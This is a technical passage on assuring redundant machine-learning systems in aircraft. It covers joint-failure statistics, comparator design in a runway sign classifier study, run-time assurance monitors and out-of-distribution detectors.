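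Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave language models pairs of opposite claims, such as "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*", exactly one of which was true. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check detected 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the data set.

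Developers of a runway detector might test it by mirroring an image and checking whether the predicted corners mirror too, as they should. If they do not, the model is wrong on at least one version. But a labelling error that puts the start of the runway 300 metres too early would appear in both versions, so this check would miss it.

Kuncheva and Whitaker, in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten measures of difference that use only whether each classifier's answer is right or wrong. They include the disagreement rate and the "double fault", which is the joint failure rate. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures with the accuracy of combined classifiers. Only double fault and a measure of input difficulty correlated reasonably well with accuracy, and only for some ways of combining the classifiers.

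Internal similarity is an even less direct measure. Wald and colleagues made two networks almost completely dissimilar at one layer, yet most joint failures remained. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' text answers with simple classifiers that read the models' internal signals. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers, with an average *r* of 0.28 against 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors from the internal signals. Its best score was 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only about 0.65 on new kinds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers could use such a detector to choose images for inspection, but they would still have to count the errors.

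### How many trials a claim needs

If the true joint failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no joint failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95 per cent upper bound after a test with no joint failures. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, developers therefore need about 300,000 trials without a joint failure. If failures occur, they need more:

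| Joint failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050,000 |

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that measuring the two models' failure rates separately, showing that their failures have a low correlation and multiplying the rates takes almost as many trials as testing the pair directly. Suppose each model fails once in 1,000 trials and the target is one joint failure in a million. The correlation must then be no more than about 0.001, the failure rate of one model. Even if the true correlation is zero, it takes about 2.7 million trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is within this limit, while testing the pair directly takes 3 million. Both methods need so many trials because they depend on joint failures, which are rare.

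Developers can test the pair as one system and count its wrong outputs, which avoids assuming independence between the channels. The trials themselves must be independent and resemble actual use. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, point out that standard statistics can estimate a system's reliability from realistic testing, but don't make use of its two-channel structure. They extend the standard method with Bayesian inference to use that structure.

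### Why video frames are not independent trials

At 1,800 images per approach, 300,000 images may come from only 167 approaches. If neither model has a long error on any of them, the upper bound on the fraction of approaches where both fail is 3/167, or about one in 56. The claim of one in 100,000 per image would be valid only if each image were an independent trial.

Frames from the same approach can remain correlated even when fewer are used, because low sun or worn markings can affect the whole approach. For driving, Gottschalk and colleagues assumed that little correlation remains between frames taken 10 metres apart, but an aircraft at 140 knots covers that distance in about 0.14 seconds. Separate approaches can also be related, for example if they all use one runway in the same week's weather.

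The uncertainty calculation has to preserve these connections. Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the test results and recalculates the statistic each time. In each sample, some items appear several times and others not at all. They draw individual images, which suits separate photographs. For video, developers should draw whole flights and keep all the frames from each one. If the joint failures come from a few flights, the statistic will then vary widely between samples, correctly reflecting the uncertainty in the estimate.

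Bootstrapping by whole flights works poorly when there are few flights. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 15 business cases, resampled whole cases. In a simulation, its nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92 per cent of the time with 15 cases and 91 per cent with 12. The bootstrap also fails when there are no joint failures, because every new sample has none and the interval shrinks to zero. The 3/*n* bound still works in that case, with *n* as the number of independent approaches or flights.

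Retraining the models and testing them again on the same inputs does not help either. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026), a medical study with 26 test patients, notes that its repeated training runs showed how stable the training was but added no patients. Similarly, testing ten retrained versions of a runway model on the same 167 approaches provides evidence about only those 167 approaches.

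### Gaps and labels that the test shares with the models

Even a large test does not reveal joint failures in conditions it leaves out. Suppose no images in the table's test show snow, but 1 per cent of images in service do, and both models are wrong on half of those. The joint failure rate in service is then 0.99 × 0.2 per cent + 0.01 × 50 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent, which is three and a half times the measured rate.

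Such gaps are likely when the same people choose the training and test images, and there is no simple way to check for them. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research project for EASA, tested methods for assessing whether a data set is complete and representative. Most did not measure these properties directly, and all needed careful interpretation by experts.

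Errors in the test labels can make joint failures look either rarer or more common than they are. If the test labels repeat a mistake from the training labels, both models get credit for the same wrong answer, and their joint failures are counted as "both right". If a label is wrong by chance, two correct models both appear to fail. Random mistakes in 0.1 per cent of the labels would add about 100 false joint failures to a test of 100,000 images, which is half the 200 in the example.

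Developers should inspect every joint failure. Correcting only those cases can lower the count of joint failures but never raise it, so developers also need to use surveyed coordinates to relabel a random sample of the images that both models seemed to get right. If they find no shared error in 3,000 independently chosen images, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all such images contain one.

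### Measuring within operating conditions

An average can hide the condition in which redundancy fails. The next table divides the same 100,000 images by weather:

| Condition | Images | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | Expected if independent | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98,000 | 700 | 550 | 10 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Fog | 2,000 | 300 | 250 | 190 | 38 | 0.65 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 8 | 0.22 |

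The models are nearly independent in clear weather, but in fog they fail together on almost one image in ten. The average joint failure rate in the test therefore depends on how many foggy images the developers included. At an airport where fog affects 10 per cent of images, the rate would be about 1 per cent, five times the test average.

EASA suggests that developers look for regions of the operational design domain where a model's error is unusually high. For a redundant pair, they can divide the domain into bands of weather, distance and light, and look for bands where joint failures or matching errors are unusually common. They should choose the bands before they see the results, or they may draw the boundaries around clusters that arose by chance.

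Dividing the data reduces the evidence in each band. The 2,000 foggy images could come from little more than one approach, in which case the 190 joint failures could be a single episode. Four kinds of weather, three distances and three light levels make 36 bands. To be 95 per cent confident in all 36 upper bounds together, developers have to replace 3/*n* with about 6.6/*n* in each band, which more than doubles the trials needed. They can collect data from extra flights in rare conditions, as long as they weight each band by its frequency in service when calculating the overall rate.

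### Whether independence within conditions is enough

In the example, the weather does not fully explain why the two models fail together. If their errors were independent within each weather condition, as developers might argue, there would be about 4 joint failures in clear weather and 38 in fog, a total of roughly 41 after rounding. The actual total is 200, so something else is making the models fail on the same foggy images. The fog may be thicker in some of them, or the models may share a flaw in their training data.

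Narrower bands may explain more of the joint failures, but failures within a band may still not be independent. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to make different mistakes and grouped images by the networks' uncertainty. The lowest *r* in any group was 0.07, which they judged too high to assume independence.

A pair of models can also be unsafe in a condition even if their failures within it are independent. In fog, A fails on 15 per cent of images and B on 12.5 per cent, so if these failures were independent, both models would be wrong on 1.9 per cent of foggy images. Fog would be a common cause of the higher failure rates, so the developers would have to exclude it from the operational design domain or add protection against it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that different sensor principles can reduce the influence of such shared factors but not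 eliminate it.

An argument for redundancy doesn't always have to assume that the channels fail independently. Under any given condition, two channels can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails. Suppose a visible-light channel fails on one image in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night, while an infrared channel does the opposite. If half the images are taken by day and half at night, each channel fails on about one image in 200 overall. But both fail on at most one image in 10,000, even if their errors are strongly correlated within each condition.

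This argument needs only separate measurements of each channel, but the channels must have different strengths. It gives no benefit in the fog example, because B is the better model in both kinds of weather. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* also treats differences in failure rates between operating regimes as important for predicting the reliability of a particular pair of programs.

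### A test procedure

No authority has published a standard procedure for this test. A reasonable one would be:

1. Agree with the authority on the error limit, the comparator threshold, the operating bands and the highest acceptable rate of matching errors.
2. Freeze both models and test the converted versions on the aircraft's processors.
3. Have a separate team collect new flights and label the images from surveyed coordinates.
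4. Run both models on every image, and store their full outputs with the flight, time, distance, weather and light.
5. Fill in the two-by-two table for each band, per image and per approach, and count matching errors separately.
6. Calculate upper limits by resampling whole flights. If there are few or no joint failures, calculate them from the number of independent approaches.
7. Inspect every joint failure and a random sample of the images that both models seemed to get right.
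8. Compare the worst band, as well as the weighted average, with the agreed limit.
9. If the results lead to retraining, collect new flights for the next test.

Several results should make developers and authorities suspicious:

| Result | Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low *r*, but one model is much less accurate | Its extra errors lower *r* without reducing joint failures | Compare the joint counts |
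| No joint failures | Too few independent trials | Calculate 3/*n* with approaches, not images |
| Most joint failures come from one or two flights | The test may contain only one or two real events | Collect more flights in those conditions |
| Low *r*, measured before the system rejects uncertain outputs | The confident errors that remain may be mostly shared | Repeat the count after rejection |
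| Almost no errors on images labelled by the training team | The labels may repeat the models' mistakes | Relabel a random sample independently |
| *r* falls with each round of retraining and testing | The developers may have fitted the models to the test | Use flights that nobody has used before |

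## Designing the comparator, with a runway sign classifier as the example

Two models that make different errors protect an aircraft only if a comparator detects their disagreement in flight. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built a comparator for two neural networks that recognise airport signs and set its threshold from test data. They published enough detail for others to check their argument.

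### Comparing two channels and voting among three

When the outputs of two channels differ, a comparator cannot identify which one is wrong, so it withholds both. With three channels, a voter can use the output that at least two of them share.

| Arrangement | One channel wrong | Two wrong in different ways | Two wrong in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-channel comparison | No output | No output | Wrong output |
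| Three-channel majority vote | Correct output | No output | Wrong output |

If each channel is wrong on one input in 100 and the errors are uncorrelated, the comparator withholds about 2 per cent of outputs, and both channels are wrong on 0.01 per cent of inputs. With three such channels, at least two are right on 99.97 per cent of inputs, so the voter almost always gives an output. The third channel therefore improves availability, but it reduces integrity because any of three pairs can now produce a matching error, which lets through up to three times as many wrong outputs.

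Correlated errors make a comparator seem to work better than it does. If the same two channels have an error correlation of 0.6, they are both wrong on about 0.6 per cent of inputs. The comparator then withholds only 0.8 per cent of outputs, which operators would welcome, but it may pass 60 times as many wrong outputs as it would if the errors were independent.

Numerical outputs rarely match exactly, so comparators and voters need a tolerance, which complicates voting. If three channels give positions of 0, 3 and 6 metres and the tolerance is 4 metres, the middle value agrees with both others, but the outer two do not agree with each other. Designers need a rule for these cases, such as always using the middle value.

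Blocking an output is useful only if the aircraft can do without it. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown in their FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Three cameras each feed a neural network. Paul and colleagues rate both wrong steering and loss of steering as catastrophic, so blocking the output would replace one catastrophic failure with another unless a backup took over.

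The design announces a failure when all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. It does not announce one when two networks agree on a wrong position. None of the four listed requirements requires the networks to differ. The network examined had a loss of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on morning, afternoon and overcast images, and three copies of it would share that weakness.

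### Assurance for the comparator itself

A comparator needs at least the assurance level of the function it protects. In the sign classifier, the comparator passes one network's output to the rest of the aircraft, so a mistake in its code could corrupt that output even when both networks are right.

Fenn and colleagues describe a typical allocation for a level A function, with a simple monitor at level A and the complex function it checks at level C. For a trained model, they attach conditions to this reduction in level. Designers can take credit for the reduction only once, and no failure of the model may disable the monitor. The monitor must also detect every failure condition of the model under all operating conditions, which they consider may not be feasible. A comparator of two networks cannot detect errors that both networks share.

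Some comparator faults stay hidden for a long time. If a programming mistake makes the comparator compare one network's output with itself, it never finds a difference, and it still passes every test in which both networks' outputs are correct. Developers can expose this fault by feeding the comparator pairs of outputs that should disagree. The aircraft can repeat this test each time the system starts.

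### The sign classifier and its eight requirements

The classifier receives images from a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxis. It draws a box around each sign and assigns the sign to a class. In the first version, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, used two classes, red signs with mandatory instructions and yellow signs with information. They described three possible uses:

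- **Pilot information.** The system reads signs out to the pilots, who can still see them. An error has minor effects, so level D is enough.
- **Safety monitor.** The system warns the crew about a sign such as "no entry" and brakes if they do not react. The pilots can override it, and it works only during taxiing. This use needs level C.
- **Autonomous taxiing.** The aircraft steers by the signs, which requires level B or A.

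The first version had one network and aimed at level D. The 2023 study aimed at level C for the safety monitor, with two networks at level D each. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) justifies the lower level for the networks. This approach corresponds to the option in the aircraft standard that allows level D for two independent members that contribute to a major failure condition.

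Dmitriev and colleagues wrote eight requirements for this architecture:

| | Requirement | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Two dissimilar networks detect signs independently | YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN |
| A2 | A safety monitor compares the outputs and blocks them if they differ too much | A comparator for sign class and box position |
| A3 | Different network architectures | One-stage and two-stage detectors |
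| A4 | Independent data sets for training and testing | Images from FlightGear and from X-Plane |
| A5 | Different programming languages | MATLAB and Python |
| A6 | Dissimilar electronic hardware | Tests on the models only, not on aircraft hardware |
| A7 | Different people implement the networks | A separate developer for each |
| A8 | Different people or groups verify the networks | No details |

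YOLOv2, reused from the first version, predicts boxes and classes in a single pass and has a 19-layer base network. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them, and has a 50-layer base network. Its developer kept nearly all the default settings because the network reached the required performance without further tuning.

The image sets come from two flight simulators, and the team kept them in separate repositories to prevent images leaking between them. The original FlightGear set had 500 images, 30 per cent of them for testing. YOLOv2 exceeded 99 per cent average precision on a test set that also included about 50 real frames from online videos. Faster R-CNN reached 100 per cent on its own test set.

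Some of these differences may disappear when the networks are installed on an aircraft. Aircraft computers do not normally run MATLAB or Python, so developers would translate both networks into other code, possibly with the same tool. Dmitriev and colleagues do not report the networks' starting weights. Public weights trained on ImageNet exist for both base networks, and if both started from them, they would also share that training data.

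### Overlap of boxes and the 0.32 threshold

The comparator blocks the output if the networks assign different classes or if their boxes overlap too little. Otherwise it passes on the output of the first network, YOLOv2. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / total area that the two boxes cover together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a sign is 40 pixels wide and 15 high in the image. One network's box fits it exactly, and the other's is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The boxes share 20 × 15 = 300 pixels and together cover 60 × 15 = 900, so the IoU is 0.33.

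Dmitriev and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.32, so the comparator accepts this pair. If YOLOv2 drew the misplaced box, the system outputs a box that misses half the sign, although the other network was exactly right. Their first study counted a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by more than 50 per cent, so what that study would count as an error in a single network can pass the comparator. Such an error would matter most if other software read the text inside the box, as in the first version.

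The same threshold can also make the comparator reject two acceptable boxes. If one is 13 pixels too far left and the other 13 pixels too far right, each has an IoU of 0.51 with the true box, so both count as correct. Their IoU with each other is only 0.21, so the comparator withholds the output.

To set the threshold, the team compared the two networks' boxes on the FlightGear test images and fitted a Beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1, with parameters 5.88 and 3.01. They chose 0.32 to keep availability above 95 per cent. The next table shows how many outputs other thresholds would block, based on the fitted curve. The middle column applies to the 40-pixel sign.

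| Minimum IoU | Largest sideways shift that passes | Outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 21 pixels | 2% |
| 0.39 | 18 pixels | 5% |
| 0.50 | 13 pixels | 15% |
| 0.70 | 7 pixels | 57% |

By this curve, a stricter threshold of 0.39 would still have met the availability target. Dmitriev and colleagues may have wanted a margin for outputs blocked for other reasons, but they do not mention one. The curve leaves out signs that one network misses entirely. These have no overlap, so the comparator would block them in addition to the 2 per cent.

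The published statistics also contain an error. Dmitriev and colleagues give the IoU values a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.66 × 0.34), or about 0.47. A Beta distribution with their parameters has a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The copy of *Runway Sign Classifier* in NASA's repository repeats the 0.54 and omits the Beta parameters.

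This is probably a slip, but it affects the only measurement used to set the threshold. The paper's conclusion also calls the distribution normal instead of Beta. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54 would put 26 per cent of cases below the threshold, far too many for 95 per cent availability. Publishing the individual IoU values would resolve the question.

Even the correct curve depends on few images. If the FlightGear test set still had about 150 images, 2 per cent would be three images, so a different sample could easily have moved the threshold.

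Timing also affects the overlap. Faster R-CNN usually takes longer than YOLOv2, so the comparator has to wait for its output and compare it with YOLOv2's output for the same image. At 30 knots, an aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between images if the camera takes ten per second. A sign 10 metres away looks 18 per cent wider and taller in the next image. Even perfect boxes from successive images would have an IoU of at most 0.72.

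### The certification objectives

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lists objectives that developers must meet at each software level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) identifies two obstacles for neural networks. The first is that nobody can trace an individual weight to the requirement it serves. The second is that measuring which lines of code the tests have run reveals little, because a single random input can run all of them, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which this measurement does not cover.

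Neither obstacle prevents approval at level D, where the affected objectives do not apply. For level C, Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 additional objectives:

| How they addressed the objectives | Number |
|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 |
| Covered by tests of the models instead of the final code | 4 |
| Justified by the two-network architecture | 5 |

The detailed entries justify placing only four of the five objectives in the last group. For these four, the architecture substitutes for identifying requirements that arise during design, tracing the design to its requirements, covering the design with tests, and covering the code with tests. The fifth objective concerns how software components exchange data and control each other. According to its entry, conventional methods would work, but the team did not apply them in this study.

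The four objectives help developers find behaviour that nobody specified. Developers who use the architecture instead are relying on the second network to disagree whenever the first behaves in an unspecified way. The same assumption justifies level D for each network. If the networks share such behaviour, the comparator does not block it, and the developers have skipped the checks that might have found it.

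### Weaknesses in the evidence for independence

Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the two networks' boxes match, not how often both are wrong. Two boxes can have an IoU of 1 and both be in the wrong place. The team considers the shape of the distribution consistent with dissimilar networks, but small, unrelated errors in position could produce the same shape even if the networks shared all their serious errors.

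Comparing classes also gives limited protection. If the system still uses the two original classes, two networks that both misclassify a sign must choose the same wrong class, so the comparator cannot detect the error. If both networks miss a sign, their outputs also match, and the crew gets no warning.

If only one network misses a "no entry" sign, the comparator blocks the other network's correct detection and marks the output as invalid, so the aircraft can at least show the crew that the system is unavailable. A warning system could instead raise an alert when either network detects the sign. This would miss fewer signs but give more false alarms, and the designers would have to decide which error is worse.

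The choice of test images makes the agreement data harder to interpret. YOLOv2 was trained on FlightGear images, while Faster R-CNN was trained only on images from X-Plane. Some of the difference between their boxes on the FlightGear test images may therefore come from this difference in training data, and the two might agree more closely on real images. The FlightGear test images had also already influenced YOLOv2's development, because the team used test results to improve it during the first study.

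Both data sets follow one list of conditions:

- San Francisco, Boston and San Diego airports
- fair weather, rain, snow and fog
- morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk
- distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign
- a camera 1 to 1.9 metres above the ground and up to 2 metres to the side

A second simulator does not fill gaps in this list. A worn sign, or one that follows another country's rules, could be new to both networks. The listed conditions are also thinly covered. In the team's published traceability table, only 48 of 552 images show snow.

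The distances in the data sets are a more serious gap. The first study required the system to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, and the second kept this requirement. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a later braking system with a top taxiing speed of 30 knots and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. An aircraft at that speed needs about 20 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. If the classifier recognised signs only at the distances in its data sets, the aircraft would not be able to stop before the sign.

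Both networks also appear to depend on a single camera and the software that prepares its images. None of the eight requirements calls for a second camera. Dirt on the lens or a fault in that software could therefore affect both networks at once.

### Evidence that would complete the argument

The networks' individual results are too good, and the test sets too small, to show whether their errors are correlated. If YOLOv2 is wrong on less than 1 per cent of 150 images, it makes one error, and a single error reveals almost nothing about a correlation. A convincing test would need these steps:

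1. Film real taxi runs at airports outside both data sets, starting at the distance from which the aircraft must be able to stop.
2. Choose the comparator's threshold on some of these runs and measure availability on the others.
3. Run both networks on the intended hardware and count, for each sign the aircraft approaches, how often both miss it or give it the same wrong class.
4. Count the misplaced boxes that pass the comparator, including those where only YOLOv2 is wrong.
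5. Report separately how many outputs the comparator blocks because of class, position or a missed sign.

The guideline for a major failure condition is at most one failure in 100,000 flight hours. If a flight lasts four hours and the aircraft passes two "no entry" signs, as in Pai's example, the networks could make an undetected joint error on at most one sign in 50,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need to test about 150,000 independent encounters with signs and find no such error. This rough estimate is cautious because the pilots usually see the sign too, but it is about 1,000 times the number of FlightGear test images.

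Most of these encounters would have to come from independent taxi runs, and filming that many is impractical for a research group. Simulation could supply many of them if the developers showed that the networks fail on the same signs in simulated and real images. Without such evidence, the team could keep each network at level C so that it doesn't rely on independence, but it would then have to meet the tracing and coverage objectives it had used two networks to avoid.

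### Later work on sign detection

In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) assessed how errors in a neural network that detects signs could affect the group's next published system, an emergency brake. Pai, of NASA Ames, then adapted the example to derive performance requirements for the network. His version has a single channel, which he calls the weakest architecture for reliability and safety. It deals only with the warning to the crew, and a failure of that warning has minor effects.

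Pai also corrected the earlier fault analysis, which had treated a missing warning as equivalent to losing the warning function. When a network fails to detect a sign, the system still appears to be working, so the crew have no reason to take extra care. A comparator of two networks has the same problem when both fail to detect the sign.

This system compares successive images instead of using a second network. It confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of 12 images. If the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm about five signs in 100,000, which is within Pai's limit of 20. But if one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images, the failure rate is at least 100 in 100,000. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and uses the formula that assumes they are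 only to set requirements, not to verify that the network meets them. He calculates that one of the supporting performance estimates alone needs about 26,000 independent samples.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites the runway sign classifier as a demonstration that machine learning is compatible with conventional assurance up to level C. The classifier study shows how developers could organise the work and which objectives cause difficulty, but it supports compatibility at level C only if the two networks fail independently, and nobody has measured whether they do.

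## Handling errors that the models still share

When developers can't show that two models fail independently, they can add protection that does not depend on training, or stop using the models in conditions where both may fail. Adding a third model trained the same way does not solve the problem. In the runway-locating example, models A and B still share a labelling rule, gaps in their training images, a navigation database and the limits of visible light, and no single protection covers all of these.

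### A backup that does a simpler job

A functionally independent channel does a different job from the models, so it does not share their requirements. The Certification Management Team admits that it is difficult to set clear criteria for how different the job must be.

Such a channel may be feasible even if, as Delseny and colleagues object, no conventional method performs as well as the learned one. They suggest that a conventional implementation can keep the system safe while the learned one provides the performance. The conventional implementation then has to do only the part of the job on which safety depends.

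During an approach, a backup may only have to climb away from the ground. For this it needs the aircraft's attitude, speed and height and a route clear of terrain, but no camera or labelled images, so a wrong labelling rule can't affect it. But it does not land the aircraft, so the flight still needs enough fuel and another way to land, such as radio guidance or a pilot who can see the runway.

After touchdown, the aircraft may no longer be able to climb away. In the FAA-sponsored runway alignment study by Paul and colleagues, even losing the steering is catastrophic, so a backup would have to keep steering. It could, for example, use inertial sensors to hold the runway's published direction. A track error of half a degree would carry the aircraft about 13 metres sideways over 1,500 metres. A runway 45 metres wide has 22.5 metres on each side of the centreline, so this crude backup might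 be good enough in calm air but not in a strong crosswind.

A backup also needs a trigger, which a comparator cannot provide when both models make the same mistake.

### Monitors that hand over to a simpler controller

**Run-time assurance** provides a trigger by checking a function while it operates. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes the method for functions that developers have not assured in the usual way:

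1. An input manager rejects invalid data and checks that measurements are physically consistent with one another.
2. The "complex function", here the pair of models, normally guides the aircraft.
3. A safety monitor checks the function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both against a threshold set inside the limits of safe operation.
4. If the monitor finds a value beyond the threshold, a switch passes control to a recovery function.
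5. The monitor may return control when the complex function behaves acceptably again.

One of ASTM's examples is a system on US Air Force F-16 fighters, in which the complex function is the pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back once the flight path is clear of terrain.

The safety case then rests on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by members of the group that revised the standard, explain that these parts need the assurance level of the function they protect, which is level A for the runway example. The recovery function may perform less well than the models, but it must be safe wherever they operate. The arrangement covers only the conditions in which both parts work:

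coverage = (conditions where a monitor works) ∩ (conditions where a recovery function works)

ASTM requires designers to use the system only within this coverage. If the coverage has a gap, they must develop another monitor or recovery function, or prohibit operation there.

One gap in a landing system's protection is close to the ground. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery. Suppose the monitor takes one second to confirm an error, the switch takes half a second, and the aircraft needs three more seconds to stop descending. On a 3-degree path at 140 knots, the aircraft descends about 11 metres in that time. If it starts lower than that and is heading for the ground beside the runway, it will hit the ground before it can climb.

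A monitor can also share the models' error. The wrong labelling rule from the earlier example makes both models place the runway 300 metres too close. When the touchdown point is 2,000 metres away, the aircraft is at a height of 89 metres instead of 105. If the monitor uses the models' distance to calculate the height the aircraft should be at, it also gets 89 metres. Over level ground, the radio altimeter reads 89 metres, so the monitor detects no error. A monitor that gets the distance from satellite navigation and separately surveyed runway coordinates calculates 105 metres and detects the error.

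Checks on movement miss the same error. At 140 knots, the reported position should change by about 7 metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart. A sudden jump would fail such a check, but a constant offset of 300 metres cancels out when the monitor subtracts one position from the next. A conventional image-processing program would not depend on the training labels, but if it used the same camera, glare from low sun could disrupt it too. The Certification Management Team wants applicants to ensure that the error cannot affect the monitor's response either, so the recovery function must not rely on the models' position.

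Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system whose monitor combines several such checks. It can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off the centreline, if a conventional vision program's output conflicts with the neural network's, or if a learned detector flags the image as unfamiliar. Only the navigation check does not use images.

Cima and colleagues doubt that run-time assurance works in general. Finding a safe recovery may be the hardest part, since an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. Recognising danger may also need a monitor as complex as the function it checks, in which case developers could probably build a more reliable system by improving the function. Even a perfect monitor only detects failures and does not make them less frequent. These objections are strong for a monitor that must recognise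 a vehicle on the runway, but weaker for one that compares a height with a distance.

Cima and colleagues note that EASA did not recognise the 2017 edition of the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, but wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind and says only that it may apply to aspects of crewed aircraft.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting monitors use the learned component's outputs, which designers normally prohibit. They also derive conditions under which the system stays safe. For a runway system, those conditions would have to rule out the height check that uses the models' own distance estimate.

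### Detecting unfamiliar images

If neither model has seen snow, both may fail in it. A detector that compares each new image with the training images could reveal the problem even when the models agree. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use runway detection to illustrate three kinds of monitoring that researchers have largely developed separately:

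- **Operating conditions:** is the aircraft inside the operational design domain?
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** does the image differ from the training data?
- **Model errors:** is the model likely to be wrong on this image?

The simplest detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure properties of the image. Cima and colleagues suggest brightness, contrast and entropy, which indicates how much texture an image has. Such a detector can miss a problem if software has already brightened a dark image, because the brightness then looks normal even though the lost detail has not been restored. More elaborate detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in the training set.

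An average over the whole image can easily miss small differences. In a LARD 2.0 image taken from 6,000 metres away, a runway 45 metres wide covers only about seven of the 1,024 columns of pixels, so worn markings hardly change the average. Measuring parts of the image separately, which Cima and colleagues also describe, would help.

A more serious limitation is that models also make mistakes on familiar images. If labellers marked the start of a runway in the wrong place, that runway still looks like any other in the training set. In the runway alignment study, night images made up a quarter of the training data, yet the network performed much worse on them than on the other images.

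Dario and colleagues describe detecting unfamiliar inputs as at best a rough proxy for detecting model errors, because a model can be right on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one. They add that researchers designed most methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs to work with image classifiers, and very few to work with networks that locate objects, such as runway detectors.

Detectors of unfamiliar conditions also raise false alarms. Suppose one approach in 1,000 meets unfamiliar conditions, and a detector flags 95 per cent of these but also 2 per cent of ordinary approaches. In 100,000 approaches, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 1,998 false alarms, or about 21 for every correct alarm.

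Run-time monitors also typically report only whether a system has violated a constraint, not how likely it is to fail (*CUBICS*, 2026).

Cima and colleagues nevertheless consider this detection essential and would develop the detector and the network together at a high assurance level. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the reliability of such detectors was not guaranteed. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues' list of open questions still included how to define an abnormal image and how to detect a model's failures in flight. An applicant can install a detector as an additional precaution but has little basis for claiming credit for it.

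### Restricting the conditions of use

Developers can prohibit using the models in conditions where they know both fail, and some of these restrictions are easy to apply. Software can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and location and withhold guidance when the sun would shine into the camera. The operator can also limit landings to runways where test flights have shown that the models' positions match surveyed coordinates. These flights would reveal a wrongly labelled runway start before the system enters service there, although new markings or construction could make the results outdated.

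Other conditions are harder to determine in flight. Fog can vary along the approach, and a visibility report may be several minutes old. *CUBICS* notes that it may be uncertain whether a system is in rain or darkness. Failing to exclude even a few hard images removes much of the benefit. In the earlier calculation with 1 per cent hard images, excluding all of them reduced the joint failure rate to one in 100 million. Excluding only 95 per cent of them would leave it at about one in 200,000.

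Dario and colleagues point out that a limit that makes sense for the aircraft may not be the right one for the model. For example, a rule may require good visibility when the models' real difficulty is a wet runway that looks like the dark ground around it.

Restrictions protect only against weaknesses that somebody has found and can describe. They also reduce availability, and conditions can change after an approach has begun.

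### Supporting arguments for the remaining exposure

Some exposure to shared errors will usually remain. The Certification Management Team allows applicants to justify this exposure by citing service history, simplicity, extra testing and crew action only where practical protection in the design is not available, and none of these counts as error tolerance.

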